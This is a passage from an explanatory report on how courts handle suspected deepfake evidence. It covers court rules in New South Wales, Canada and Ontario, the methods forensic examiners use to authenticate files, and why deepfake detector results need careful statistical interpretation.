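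Act 250 also governs when parties to a civil case raise disputes over fake evidence. Under Article 1551, a party with a "reasonable suspicion" that the other side's exhibits are false must say so at a pretrial conference or a pretrial hearing on admissibility. A party who knows or has reason to know that its own exhibits are false must disclose this. The second duty also applies to people without lawyers, but someone who deliberately fabricated a video is unlikely to comply. Neither duty covers demonstrative exhibits, such as an animation illustrating a witness's testimony.

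The rule on timing could have helped in *Troy*, where the lawyers didn't raise their dispute over the arrest video until just before trial. At a hearing a week earlier, the judge could have asked how each side got its footage, and the jury might never have heard the accusation that Lamont Lee had manufactured his copy.

Reasonable suspicion is also a lower threshold than the one in the federal draft. A tenant who cannot afford an examiner could meet it by pointing out that the landlord's recording mentions a repair that happened after the recording was supposedly made. However, the Act does not say what should happen once the threshold is met. It leaves the test for admitting evidence unchanged, so testimony from a sincere witness who recognises the voice may still be enough to have the recording admitted.

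Enforcement could also be uneven. Judges do not have to hold pretrial conferences, and Article 1551 sets no specific penalty for raising a suspicion late. It does let a judge make a party or lawyer pay the expenses caused by disobeying a pretrial order, so a judge who wants early warning of deepfake claims should put a deadline in the order.

None of this would help in Schlegel's restraining order example, because the person asking for the order may have no lawyer and the other spouse is not there to say the evidence might be fake.

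### Declaring whether AI was used

The Supreme Court of New South Wales forbids using generative AI to write the content of an affidavit (a written statement made under oath), a witness statement or a character reference. It also forbids using AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each document must state that generative AI did not produce its content. These rules, known as SC Gen 23, took effect on February 3, 2025, and the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts and reproduces them.

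Chief Justice Andrew Bell said the rules were meant to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the profession (Neilson, 2024, *'Not a substitute'*). The rules also protect witnesses' evidence. If a witness tells a lawyer "I think it was him", drafting software might change that to "I recognised him", and the witness might sign without noticing.

The ban is hard to apply in borderline cases. Witnesses are allowed to use software that only corrects spelling or grammar, and lawyers are allowed to use AI for work before the drafting. But many grammar tools now offer to rewrite whole sentences, so a witness who accepts a suggestion could break the rule without realising it.

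The declaration does much less about fake recordings. It covers exhibits that the witness prepared for the case, such as a chart of missed payments, but not exhibits that already existed. Voicemails, text messages and dashcam clips usually existed before the case, so a party can submit them without any statement about AI. The ban does extend to other material that a party offers in evidence, so submitting a deepfake breaks the rules, but a practice note is unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to deceive a court.

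A declaration can still be useful after a fake comes to light, because a signed false statement is easier to punish than silence. In *Mendones*, the judge had to order the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath once the videos looked suspicious. New South Wales could get similar answers earlier by requiring anyone who attaches a recording to say how they obtained it and who made it. An honest witness could do this briefly, while a forger would have to invent details that the other side could check.

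Lawyers who break the rules risk contempt proceedings and can have the material thrown out, Neilson reports. Experts need the court's permission before using generative AI to prepare a report. They must disclose which parts it helped to produce and normally keep a record of their prompts and settings. The practice note gives software that analyses sound or video as an example, so an examiner would need permission to use generative AI on a disputed recording.

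The court allows AI for legal arguments, but authors who use it must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. They must check references to the evidence in a similar way. They cannot rely solely on another AI tool for these checks.

The approach has spread within the state. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) announced matching changes to the civil procedure rules, and the Local Court's *Practice Note* (2025) adopted SC Gen 23 from January 12, 2026. SC Gen 23 may soon change. Bell's *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (2025) invited lawyers to comment on it by December 18, 2025, and UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) lists it as under review. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive Gen AI rule*, Bell has called the court's approach more cautious than most and is "unapologetic" about it, but accepts that better technology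 may deal with some of the concerns.

Several Canadian courts require lawyers to disclose whether and how they used AI, but do not generally ban its use. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* lists the Federal Court and courts in Nova Scotia, Yukon and Manitoba among the courts with this requirement. Disclosure helps a judge decide which filings to check closely. It helps less when a client supplies a fake photograph, because the lawyer may not know there is anything to disclose.

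### Guidance for judges

On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judiciary, released guidance intended to improve how judges assess digital evidence. It includes checklists for different kinds of AI evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). As Lee explains, the guidance creates no new law and does not bind anyone.

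The Council asks judges to treat authentication, weight and whether an item is reliable enough for its purpose as separate questions. It also distinguishes a challenge to a file from a challenge to what the file shows, because storage logs and metadata can resolve only the first.

This distinction matters in Canada because the Canada Evidence Act presumes that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if the system storing it was working properly, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026). Kelly Friedman, a litigator quoted in the article, says many deepfakes can easily meet that standard. The Council cannot change the statute, but it warns judges not to treat routine use of a system as proof of authenticity. A judge who has to admit a doubtful recording can still give it little weight.

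Lee thinks one of the most practical suggestions is to ask who is vouching for the evidence. Somebody should be able to say where a recording came from, who downloaded it, whether anyone altered it and whether it shows what happened. The Council tells judges to listen for cautious phrases such as "I received this video from another person", because a witness can have a file without being able to confirm what it shows.

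The question is a good one, but judges should interpret the answer carefully. An honest witness who received a clip from a neighbour ought to use cautious language, while a mother who has mistaken a cloned voice for her son's may show no doubt. A cautious answer should lead the judge to ask to hear from the neighbour, but it should not make the clip seem less genuine than one from a more confident witness.

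When a recording has been enhanced with AI, the Council wants judges to ask whether the original is available and whether the software only clarified existing detail or also filled in missing detail. These questions would have been more useful at Kyle Rittenhouse's trial than a demand for expert testimony about zooming.

The Council treats an affidavit or witness statement written with AI's help as the evidence of the person who adopts it. A judge should find out whether that person reviewed the document, can explain the basis for each statement and can separate personal knowledge from what the software wrote. Compared with the ban in New South Wales, this is easier on a witness who writes badly and used a chatbot for help. But it works only if someone questions the witness, which doesn't happen in disputes that courts decide entirely on paper.

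The Council also encourages the parties to preserve files in their original format and disclose them early if a dispute over authenticity seems likely. This would help challengers more than anything else in the guidance, but a judge has to choose to act on it.

Canadian judges have had little experience with actual deepfakes. Mach found no reported Canadian civil ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Emily Hazlett, another litigator, told her that the cases so far have typically been criminal ones in which someone claimed that credible evidence was fake. *Medow*, one of the Ontario decisions that the Council cites, was such a case.

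### Rules still in draft

Ontario may go beyond guidance and adopt rules on AI evidence. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent draft rules to the province's attorney general, and the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised text in November 2026. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes one rule for material that a party openly presents as AI-generated and another for undisclosed AI-generated material, including deepfakes. Under the second rule, once a court found that an item was undisclosed AI-generated material, it would presume the item inadmissible.

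The presumption applies only after a judge finds that AI generated the evidence, so it does not settle the hardest disputes. If a judge thinks a voicemail is as likely to be real as fake, the presumption does not apply. Under the draft federal rule, the judge would exclude the same voicemail once the opponent had made the first showing.

Ontario's presumption could matter more to people who used AI innocently. A father might run a noisy recording of a real conversation through software that rebuilds unclear speech, and not think to mention it. If the court classed the result as undisclosed AI-generated material, he would have to overcome the presumption, perhaps by producing the original recording. That seems fair if he still has it, but harsh if the software overwrote it.

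A separate reform proposed in Ontario could make fakes harder to uncover. Wilbur writes that parties would hand over the documents they rely on and those they know the other side would need, instead of everything relevant. Someone who has forged a screenshot is unlikely to volunteer the messages around it. Most cases would also have only about three hours of oral examination, which would leave less time to question a witness about where a file came from.

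The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows that Utah had its own drafts of Rules 707 and 901 in January 2025, prompted by the federal committee's work. Copying the unfinished federal drafts could be awkward because, as one of the state's justices pointed out, Utah's policy is to put clarifying language in the rule itself, whereas the federal committee often leaves it to an explanatory note. For example, only the note to the federal draft on deepfakes states that a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough to authenticate a suspected fake. Utah would have to write that into its rule or risk losing one of the draft's main protections.

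The work could also take a long time. The Utah committee had discussed an amendment to another rule, on completing partial quotations, at about 22 meetings since 2018. But state courts can respond to deepfakes without amending their rules. New York's highest court did so in the hacked-camera case by applying its existing reliability requirement.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Status | Who has to act | Most useful against | Main gap |
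|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, Act 250 | In force since August 2025 | Lawyers, and parties to civil cases | Crude fakes that a lawyer failed to check | Clients who deceive careful lawyers |
| England and Wales, guidance for judges | Updated October 2025 | Lawyers | Careless filings | Fakes that a lawyer accepts in good faith |
| New South Wales, SC Gen 23 | In force since February 2025, listed as under review in 2026 | Witnesses, lawyers and experts | Testimony written or reworded by AI | Fake recordings that supposedly predate the case |
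| Canadian Judicial Council, guidance on digital evidence | Released October 2026, not binding | Judges | Recordings that nobody can vouch for | Fakes backed by a sincere witness |
| Ontario, draft civil rules | Revised text expected November 2026 | Parties offering AI-generated material, and judges | Undisclosed AI material, once a court has identified it | Fakes that nobody can identify |

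## Examining a disputed file

A court that cannot tell by looking whether a file is genuine may need a forensic examiner. Skipping the examination can lead to mistakes. According to Interpol's *False Facades*, a guideline for police, the Pennsylvania detective who accused Raffaela Spone of making deepfakes had relied on a "naked eye" assessment.

An examiner checks whether the file matches what someone says about it, for example that a particular phone recorded it on a particular day and nobody has changed it since. Whether or not the file matches, the events it shows could be real or staged.

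In *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) recommends that forensic examiners start by writing down the competing propositions, such as that the image is authentic or that it is not. They then study both the structure of the file and the picture itself. Examiners may need to know what kind of tampering someone suspects, but they should hear little else about the case, because knowing that the defendant has confessed, for example, may lead them to interpret the image to fit the confession.

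### Getting the original

The examiner first asks for the original file and the device that made it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication* (2018) also recommends asking where and when someone made the recording, who was there, what equipment they used and who has held the file since. The examiner can test each answer. EDRM (2026) advises lawyers seeking this material to demand native files (files in the format the device created), put written questions to the other side and, where necessary, have an expert examine the device.

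A screenshot or forwarded copy is a poor substitute for the original file. Taking a screenshot creates a new file with its own date, and its pixels come from the display instead of the camera. Messaging apps usually shrink a video, compress it again and drop most of the metadata. The fine detail lost this way includes many of the traces an examiner needs. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021), a draft from a standards body run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that recompression, rescaling and screen grabs can mask manipulation, so a forger has good reason to send a fake through a messaging app before submitting it as evidence. But honest people forward videos every day, so a degraded copy is not suspicious by itself.

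The examiner should also ask for files made around the same time. SWGDE warns that someone can alter a single still image in ways a trained examiner may miss, and recommends working from a series of images or a video. If a tenant photographed a flooded kitchen, other pictures from the same few minutes would help. This protects less than it used to, because AI tools can now produce a matching set.

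Some security systems save footage in the manufacturer's own format. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* (2024) says it is almost impossible to edit such a file and save it again in the same format. Common formats like MP4 don't have this protection. Someone can take a video off a phone, edit it and put it back before anyone collects the phone, so finding a file on the right device does not prove where it came from.

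### Fixing the file with a hash

Before running any tests, the examiner copies the file, calculates the hash of both files and stores the original. The examiner then does all further work on the copy. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters, and nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same string. People can do that with MD5, an older function whose hashes some laboratories still record alongside SHA-256 hashes.

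As in the bar fight example, a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since someone first hashed it. A different hash is weak evidence of tampering, because forwarding a video changes its hash even if the pictures look the same. When examiners convert a video to another format, they can hash the decoded pictures instead of the whole file to check that the conversion did not change them. Interpol also suggests comparing hashes across cases, because the same hash in two unrelated cases may mean that someone reused a file.

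### Metadata and file structure

Metadata may include the camera's make and model, the time, the location and any software that has processed the file. Interpol's warning signs include a creation date later than the supposed recording, a camera that does not produce that type of file, and location tags that contradict the account. The metadata in *Mendones* listed an old iPhone, which raised a similar question.

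Free software can rewrite a file's metadata, and an honest person's phone may have the wrong time. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) therefore advises examiners not to rely on metadata alone.

The internal structure of a file is harder to fake. An MP4 video consists of nested blocks of data that hold the pictures, sound, timing and settings. A phone's software writes these blocks in a particular order, and editing programs often rearrange, add or delete some. The examiner records test videos on the same phone, or on another of the same model, and compares them with the disputed file. If the file contains a block that the phone never writes, another program has saved the file. There may be an innocent explanation, such as someone trimming the ending in an app. A skilled forger could also rebuild a fake to match the phone's structure, but would have to know that structure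 in detail.

In a sample case from SWGDE's audio guide, one party says that a recording of a conversation is continuous, and the other says that someone paused the recorder. The start of the file identifies the recorder as an Olympus and contains what look like start and stop times 36 seconds apart. The digits after them appear to give a recorded length of four seconds. If that reading is right, the recorder was paused for most of the 36 seconds, and the examiner can say so from a few bytes of data, without judging how the recording sounds.

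### Traces of the camera

The pixels on a camera sensor differ slightly in how they respond to light, because of small variations in manufacturing. A pixel that is 1% more sensitive than its neighbour records 101 where the neighbour records 100, in every picture the camera takes. Examiners call this fixed pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. A simple model of one pixel is:

recorded value = true brightness × (1 + k) + random noise

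Here k is a small number that stays the same for that pixel. To estimate the pattern, software smooths a copy of a picture and subtracts it from the original. The remainder contains the fixed pattern, random noise and some detail from the scene. Averaging the remainders from many pictures cancels most of the noise, which differs each time, and leaves the pattern. The examiner then measures how closely the disputed picture's pattern correlates with the pattern from test pictures.

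In a worked example from SWGDE's image guide, police seize two phones from a suspect and want to know whether either took some images found online. The images' metadata does not name a camera. The examiner takes test pictures with both phones, compares the pattern each camera leaves with the pattern in the online images, and concludes that one of the phones took them. The same method can expose an object pasted in from another picture, because the camera's pattern is missing from that area.

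SWGDE's video guide is more cautious, warning that pattern noise typically matches a compression scheme, and possibly a make or model, rather than one device. An examiner who links a video to someone's phone should therefore show that other phones of the same model match less well.

Darkness, low resolution and heavy compression all weaken the pattern, and stabilisation software can misalign it by shifting each frame. SWGDE and OSAC warn that failing to find a match does not rule the camera out.

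A sensor-noise match can also be misleading. Someone with enough photographs from another person's phone could estimate its noise pattern and add it to a generated image. It would be easier to play a fake on a good screen and film it with that phone, which would give the recording real sensor noise and plausible metadata. The examiner would then have to look for signs of the screen, such as its pixel grid, a reflection, or a scene that stays flat when the camera moves.

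### Traces of compression

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds the numbers that describe each block. Saving the picture again with different settings rounds those numbers again. Suppose the first save rounds to multiples of five and the second to multiples of three. The only values left between 0 and 30 are 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. A picture saved only once, with the second setting, could also contain 3, 12, 18 and 27, so the gaps reveal the earlier save.

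These traces are most informative when they appear in only part of a picture. In another of SWGDE's worked examples, most of the images show no sign of this compression, but one area of one image contains the eight-by-eight blocks. That area also differs from the rest of the picture in lighting, scale and focus. The examiner concludes that someone appears to have manipulated the image.

Repeated compression across a whole picture is much weaker evidence of tampering than a difference between its parts, because messaging apps routinely recompress images. Another round of heavy compression can also hide traces of the earlier ones. Compression analysis is better at finding pasted objects than AI-generated pictures, because an image generated in one piece has the same compression history throughout.

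### Light, geometry and sound

Examiners also check whether the scene makes physical sense. Shadows from a single lamp should point back to it, the parallel edges of a table should converge on one point, and a mirror should reflect what is in front of it. Image generators learn how pictures look and do not measure a real room, so they can get these details wrong, although newer ones do so less often. SWGDE cautions that an inconsistency may not indicate tampering. A second lamp outside the frame could explain an odd shadow.

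Some of the advice on examining scenes is out of date. In its 2025 image guide, SWGDE tells examiners to look for signs of computer-generated people in details such as fingers, hair and places where skin touches skin. It also suggests asking whether anyone had the skill, time and software to make the fake. That question was sensible when only an artist could make an adult look like a child. With current image generators, it matters little whether anyone involved had that skill, and a hand with five fingers doesn't show that an image is genuine.

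Sound recordings sometimes contain a faint hum from mains electricity. The current alternates at about 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, but the exact frequency drifts in nearly the same way across a grid. An examiner with a log of the grid's frequency can sometimes match the drift in the hum to a date and time. A sudden jump in the hum may also mark a cut. DSU Digital Sound Design's *ENF Analysis and Metadata Consistency* explains that if someone plays a recording aloud and records it again, the new file can contain two overlapping hums. But a phone running on its battery in a park may pick up no hum.

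A recorder's circuits can also add a small constant voltage, which leaves the sound wave slightly off centre. If this offset changes partway through the recording, the examiner looks for an edit at that point, though a new location or different recorder settings can also change the offset.

Most of these audio methods are better at finding edits to a real recording than at identifying a cloned voice, which software can generate in one piece, without cuts. SWGDE's audio guide dates from 2018, before voice cloning became cheap, but SWGDE still listed it as current in August 2026. Interpol thinks audio has had too little attention compared with images and video.

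### Signed records and watermarks

Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed history to each file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, writes the main standard for these records. The camera or program records what it did, adds a hash of the content and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the content without adding a new signed entry, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

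A valid signature is good evidence of which device or program produced the file, provided nobody has stolen or misused the key. It does not show that the scene was real, because a camera that signs its files can still record a screen or a staged fight.

Microsoft (2026) warns of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. Someone could try to discredit a real photograph by making a trivial change with an AI tool and circulating the version that now carries an AI label. Microsoft suggests storing signing keys in secure hardware inside the device, which would make false signatures harder to produce but would not prevent this trick.

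A missing provenance record proves very little, because many devices do not create one and a screenshot does not preserve it. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes a more durable version. It adds a watermark and a fingerprint of the content, so that people can find the record again after someone strips it from the file.

Watermarks are also much more informative when present than when missing. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes to AI-generated images and sound that people do not notice but software can detect. Finding the mark is good evidence that a tool using SynthID made or edited at least part of the file. If no mark is found, the file may still have come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or later editing may have destroyed the mark. Interpol adds that people who learn how a watermark works may be able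 to remove it from a fake or insert it into genuine material.

### Looking outside the file

SWGDE acknowledges that its video methods cannot determine whether the events in a recording were authentic, because an unaltered camera file may show a scripted scene. The examiner or the parties need other evidence to settle that question.

Outside checks can also be quicker than examining a file. Interpol describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who authorised transfers of about $25.6 million after a video call with people who appeared to be the company's finance chief and several colleagues. All the other participants were fake. The worker discovered the fraud by checking with headquarters after the money had gone. Calling the finance chief on a known number before the transfers would have been faster than examining the video.

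In a dispute over a recording, a server log may show when someone uploaded the file and from which account. A phone company's records show which mast a phone connected to, and so roughly where it was, but not who was carrying it. Another camera may show who came and went, and a witness can describe what happened outside the frame.

Records from a company with no stake in the dispute are usually stronger evidence than records that one side controls, because a forger would have to tamper with the company's records as well. Lawyers should ask for them early, before the company deletes them.

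### One video, examined twice

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill. The homeowner produces a 35-second video that seems to show the builder smashing the boiler with a hammer at 4.10 on a Tuesday afternoon. The builder denies this and says the homeowner made the video with AI. The homeowner hands over a copy sent through a messaging app. The examiner asks for the original, and two weeks later the court orders the homeowner to produce the phone.

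SWGDE's video and audio guides allow three results: consistent with an original, inconsistent with an original, or inconclusive. The table shows what the examiner finds for each result.

| Check | Forwarded copy | File on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Only the time the app saved the copy | Right model and software, recorded at 4.10 |
| File structure | Matches the messaging app | Matches test videos from the phone |
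| Sensor noise | Too weak to compare | Matches this phone much better than two others of the same model |
| Compression | At least two rounds throughout | No sign of an earlier round |
| Light, geometry and sound | Nothing clearly wrong | No sign of an edit or a filmed screen |
| Signed record or watermark | None found | None found |
| Opinion | Inconclusive | Consistent with an original |

An "inconclusive" result gives the judge little reason to change their mind in either direction, because the forwarded copy would probably have looked much the same to the examiner whether the video was genuine or not. The result does not mean that the video has a 50% chance of being fake.

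The second opinion makes the builder's story much less likely. If the homeowner had generated the video on a computer and copied it to the phone, the fake would have needed the right file structure and sensor pattern. But the homeowner might have used the phone to film a fake playing on an exceptionally good screen, or to film someone dressed as the builder. The examiner should mention both possibilities in the report.

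The parties then look for other records. The boiler sends data to its manufacturer, whose server shows the boiler went offline at 4.11. A neighbour's doorbell camera shows the builder arriving at 4.02 and leaving at 4.15. The homeowner could have unplugged the boiler, but does not control the server or the neighbour's camera. The homeowner would also have had to stage the scene during the builder's visit. The judge can reasonably conclude the video is probably genuine.

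If reliable records had instead put the builder 30 miles away all afternoon, the examiner's opinion about the file would have been the same, but the judge would have had good reason to suspect that the scene was staged or refilmed, or that the date was wrong. If the homeowner had sold the phone before the dispute, the examiner could only have reported "inconclusive", but the server log and the doorbell footage would still have supported the homeowner.

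### How often examiners are wrong

OSAC's draft has an extra category for an image that someone has altered without misrepresenting anything, such as a photograph a client has brightened. This would help courts separate harmless edits from fakes. Both OSAC and SWGDE tell examiners not to state a numerical probability without research to support it, and to have a comparably trained colleague review the result. Two people with the same training can make the same mistake, though, especially if the reviewer already knows the first examiner's answer. SWGDE suggests blind verification to reduce this risk.

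SWGDE's guides do not give an overall error rate for examinations. A single figure would not be very useful, because an examiner with the original file and the phone has a much easier task than one with a forwarded copy.

Interpol cites a 2024 test of deepfake audio by Rodgers, Jones and colleagues, in which forensic expertise made no difference. Interpol says participants correctly identified deepfakes a third of the time, mistook deepfakes for real files a third of the time and mistook real files for deepfakes a third of the time. It does not say how often they recognised real files as real, so its summary gives no overall accuracy. If the first two figures are shares of the same total, participants identified only about half of the deepfakes. This is a reason to distrust an expert who has only listened to a recording, but it does not show how often a full examination goes wrong.

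A better test would give examiners files whose history the researchers know, including forwarded copies and fakes filmed from a screen, and would report inconclusive results as well as errors. Suppose an examiner receives 100 files, calls 60 inconclusive and is right about 38 of the other 40. The error rate among definite answers is 5%, but the examiner has correctly resolved only 38 of the 100 files. A court should ask for both figures, from tests on files in about the same condition as the disputed one.

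## Using detectors and stating what their results mean

Anyone with a doubtful file can also run it through a detector, software that scores how likely a file is to be AI-generated or altered. A detector takes seconds and costs far less than an examiner, so many people will use one first. The weight its result deserves depends on how accurate the detector is on that kind of file and how likely the file was to be fake before the test.

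### How a detector arrives at a score

Developers train a detector on thousands of files labelled as genuine or fake. The software scores each file, compares the score with the label and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds it gives most of the fakes high scores and most of the genuine files low ones. The vendor or the user then picks a threshold, often 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software flags anything above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

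Detection software learns whatever pattern separates the real files from the fake ones in its training set. That pattern could be a trace that one image generator leaves in fine detail, or it could just be that the fakes were sharper than the real photographs. A new generator may leave different traces, and then the pattern won't help identify its fakes.

Compression can remove the traces. *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling* (2026) reports one voice detector's equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine files it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. The detector's rate was 4.4% on clean recordings, 21.8% on recordings compressed as M4A files and 40.9% on MP3s.

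A voice detector's accuracy also depends on the language spoken. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on social media clips in 14 languages. One had an equal error rate of 1.4% in Hebrew and 80.4% in French, which is far worse than guessing. Some languages had few clips, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a court assessing a French recording would still want to see the detector's results for French.

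### From the laboratory to real files

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the best-known measurement of how much detectors' performance drops outside the laboratory, in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly manipulated in 2024, mostly on social media or through a free checking service used by journalists. They ran three open-source detectors for each medium on these files and compared the detectors' results with their results on older academic test sets.

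Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The table averages the AUCs of the three detectors and also gives the accuracy of the best commercial tool.

| Medium | Open-source AUC, older tests | Open-source AUC, 2024 files | Best commercial accuracy, 2024 files |
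|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 93% | 55% | 78% |
| Audio | Almost 100% | 51% | 89% |
| Images | 97% | 54% | 82% |

The files were harder than average because somebody had already found them suspicious, but most recordings in a dispute have also raised suspicion. The audio figure for commercial tools is probably too high because commercial detectors helped decide some of the labels they were scored against. When the researchers could not trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

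The best image tool was almost always right when it called an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Audio detectors were particularly weak on clips with background music, which a forger can add in a few seconds. Even after further training on some of the 2024 files, they were about 18% less accurate on these clips and missed many more fakes.

More recent tests have found similar falls. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 synthetic videos of people speaking in public, using seven recent generators. Nine detectors scored AUCs of 44% to 70% on these videos, down from 76% to 94% on an earlier collection of deepfakes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (October 2026) tested detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. All ten visual detector set-ups did worse on these images than they did on average across eight other benchmarks.

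New training data can improve a detector a great deal, but not predictably. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on videos from one generator, and its AUC on videos from Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%. When they used videos from a different generator instead, the AUC fell to 73%.

The results for voices conflict. Li and colleagues tested eleven detectors, nine of which had equal error rates below 8% on a standard laboratory test. On the social media clips, all eleven had rates of 40% to 50%. Changing the training data lowered one detector's rate to 28%. But *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the winning team's detector had a rate of 5.1% on more than 100,000 clips in several languages, many of them compressed or noisy. An older detector, not adapted to the task, had a rate of 42.6% on the same clips.

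The winners could choose their own training data and had practised on clips in which the organisers had simulated similar distortions. So a good voice detector can cope with compression if its developers prepare for it, but this doesn't show that a detector a litigant finds online can do so.

In September 2025, Lin, Lin and colleagues tested commercial detectors that ordinary people can buy, using nine on 232 political images from social media and three on 173 videos (*Fit for Purpose?*, 2025). Accuracy ranged from 49% to 94% on the images and from 45% to 77% on the videos. About four-fifths of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been more accurate than all three tools.

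Governments have started to evaluate detectors themselves, but these evaluations do not yet give courts much to rely on. The UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* describes a framework for testing tools against impersonation, fraud and sexual images, but the results were still to come in February 2026. In the United States, NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* sets out plans to teach forensic examiners to test detectors themselves. These tests would be more useful to a court than another ranking of detectors, because examiners would run them on compressed and low-quality files like those in real cases and repeat them after every software update.

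### What a flag means

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake recordings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Someone runs it on 1,000 recordings, of which 20 are fake. It flags 18 of the fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine recordings. Of the 67 flagged recordings, 18 are fake, so a flagged recording has about a 27% chance of being fake. The chance is this low because genuine recordings far outnumber fakes.

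The detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings as fake. The judge can't conclude from this that a flagged recording has a 95% chance of being fake, because the 5% is a share of genuine recordings, not of flagged ones.

A flag is 18 times as likely if a recording is fake as if it is genuine (90% divided by 5%). This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the flag itself. Multiplying the odds of fakery before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after a flag. The odds among the 1,000 recordings were 20 to 980, so after a flag they are 360 to 980, which is the same 27%.

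In the earlier example, a man's alibi contradicts a video of him threatening a neighbour. If the alibi leads a judge to put the odds that the video is fake at 1 to 1, a flag from the detector raises those odds to 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

The same calculation applies to a clean result. The detector passes 10% of fakes and 95% of genuine items, so the likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 95, or about 0.11. If the chance that the item was fake was 50% before the test, it falls to about 10%, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the item is genuine.

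| Chance of fakery before the test | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |

The chance of fakery must already be above about 5% for a flag from this detector to make fakery more likely than not. The existing evidence therefore matters at least as much as the software. It also has to be independent of whatever triggered the flag. If the judge put the odds at even because the mouth movements looked wrong, and the detector flagged the video because of the same mouth movements, multiplying the odds by 18 counts that evidence twice.

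These figures hold only if the detector performs as well on the disputed file as it did in testing. If it catches only 70% of fakes among forwarded clips and wrongly flags 20% of genuine ones, the likelihood ratio of a flag drops from 18 to 3.5. A 50% chance that a clip is fake then rises to 78% after a flag and falls to 27% after a clean result.

### When two detectors agree

A lawyer who gets a flag from one detector may run a second and present the two results as independent evidence. If they were independent, the second flag would be as strong a piece of evidence as the first. Of the 67 recordings the first detector flagged, 18 were fake and 49 were genuine. An independent second detector with the same error rates would flag about 16 of those fakes and only two or three of the genuine recordings. The chance that a recording is fake would then rise from 27% after one flag to 87% after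 two.

Detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a second detector flags 60% of the genuine recordings that the first wrongly flagged, and 95% of the fakes that the first caught. If both detectors flag a recording, the chance that it is fake is then 37%, not much higher than after the first flag.

Many detectors can make the same error. Shykula and colleagues tested nine whose developers had all trained them on the same collection of manipulated faces from 2019. On videos from Veo 3.1, eight of the nine had AUCs below 50%, meaning they tended to score the fakes lower than the genuine videos. The same eight failed in the same way on videos from Grok Imagine. A lawyer could have run those eight detectors on a fake, found that none flagged it, and mistaken their agreement for overwhelming evidence that the video was genuine.

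Combining detectors can still be worthwhile. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system of five that misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, wrongly flagging 66 and missing 40. But the errors were concentrated among heavily compressed images, and three of the five detectors depend on fine traces that compression removes, so their agreement about a screenshot should carry little weight. Pairing a detector with a phone company's records is much better than pairing it with another detector, because compressing a file doesn't affect the records.

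Running several detectors also makes it easy to find one that gives the desired answer. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine files, a genuine file has about a 23% chance of being flagged by at least one. An expert should disclose every detector used on the file, including those that didn't flag it.

### How an expert should report a result

When a detector displays "86% fake", the number may be only a score on the detector's own scale, so it does not establish an 86% chance that the file is fake. According to *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), research on detectors mostly reports accuracy and seldom checks whether such numbers are reliable as probabilities, although people use them as a measure of trust.

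To interpret a detector's score, an expert needs to know how often known fakes and known genuine files get similar scores. Suppose the expert runs 1,000 of each through the detector, and 60 of the fakes and 20 of the genuine files score between 0.8 and 0.9. A score of 0.86 is then three times as probable for a fake as for a genuine file, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the file had a 50% chance of being fake before the test, it now has a 75% chance. If it had a 2% chance, it now has about a 6% chance. Reporting only that the file was "flagged" would hide this, because a file scoring 0.51 would be flagged just like one scoring 0.99.

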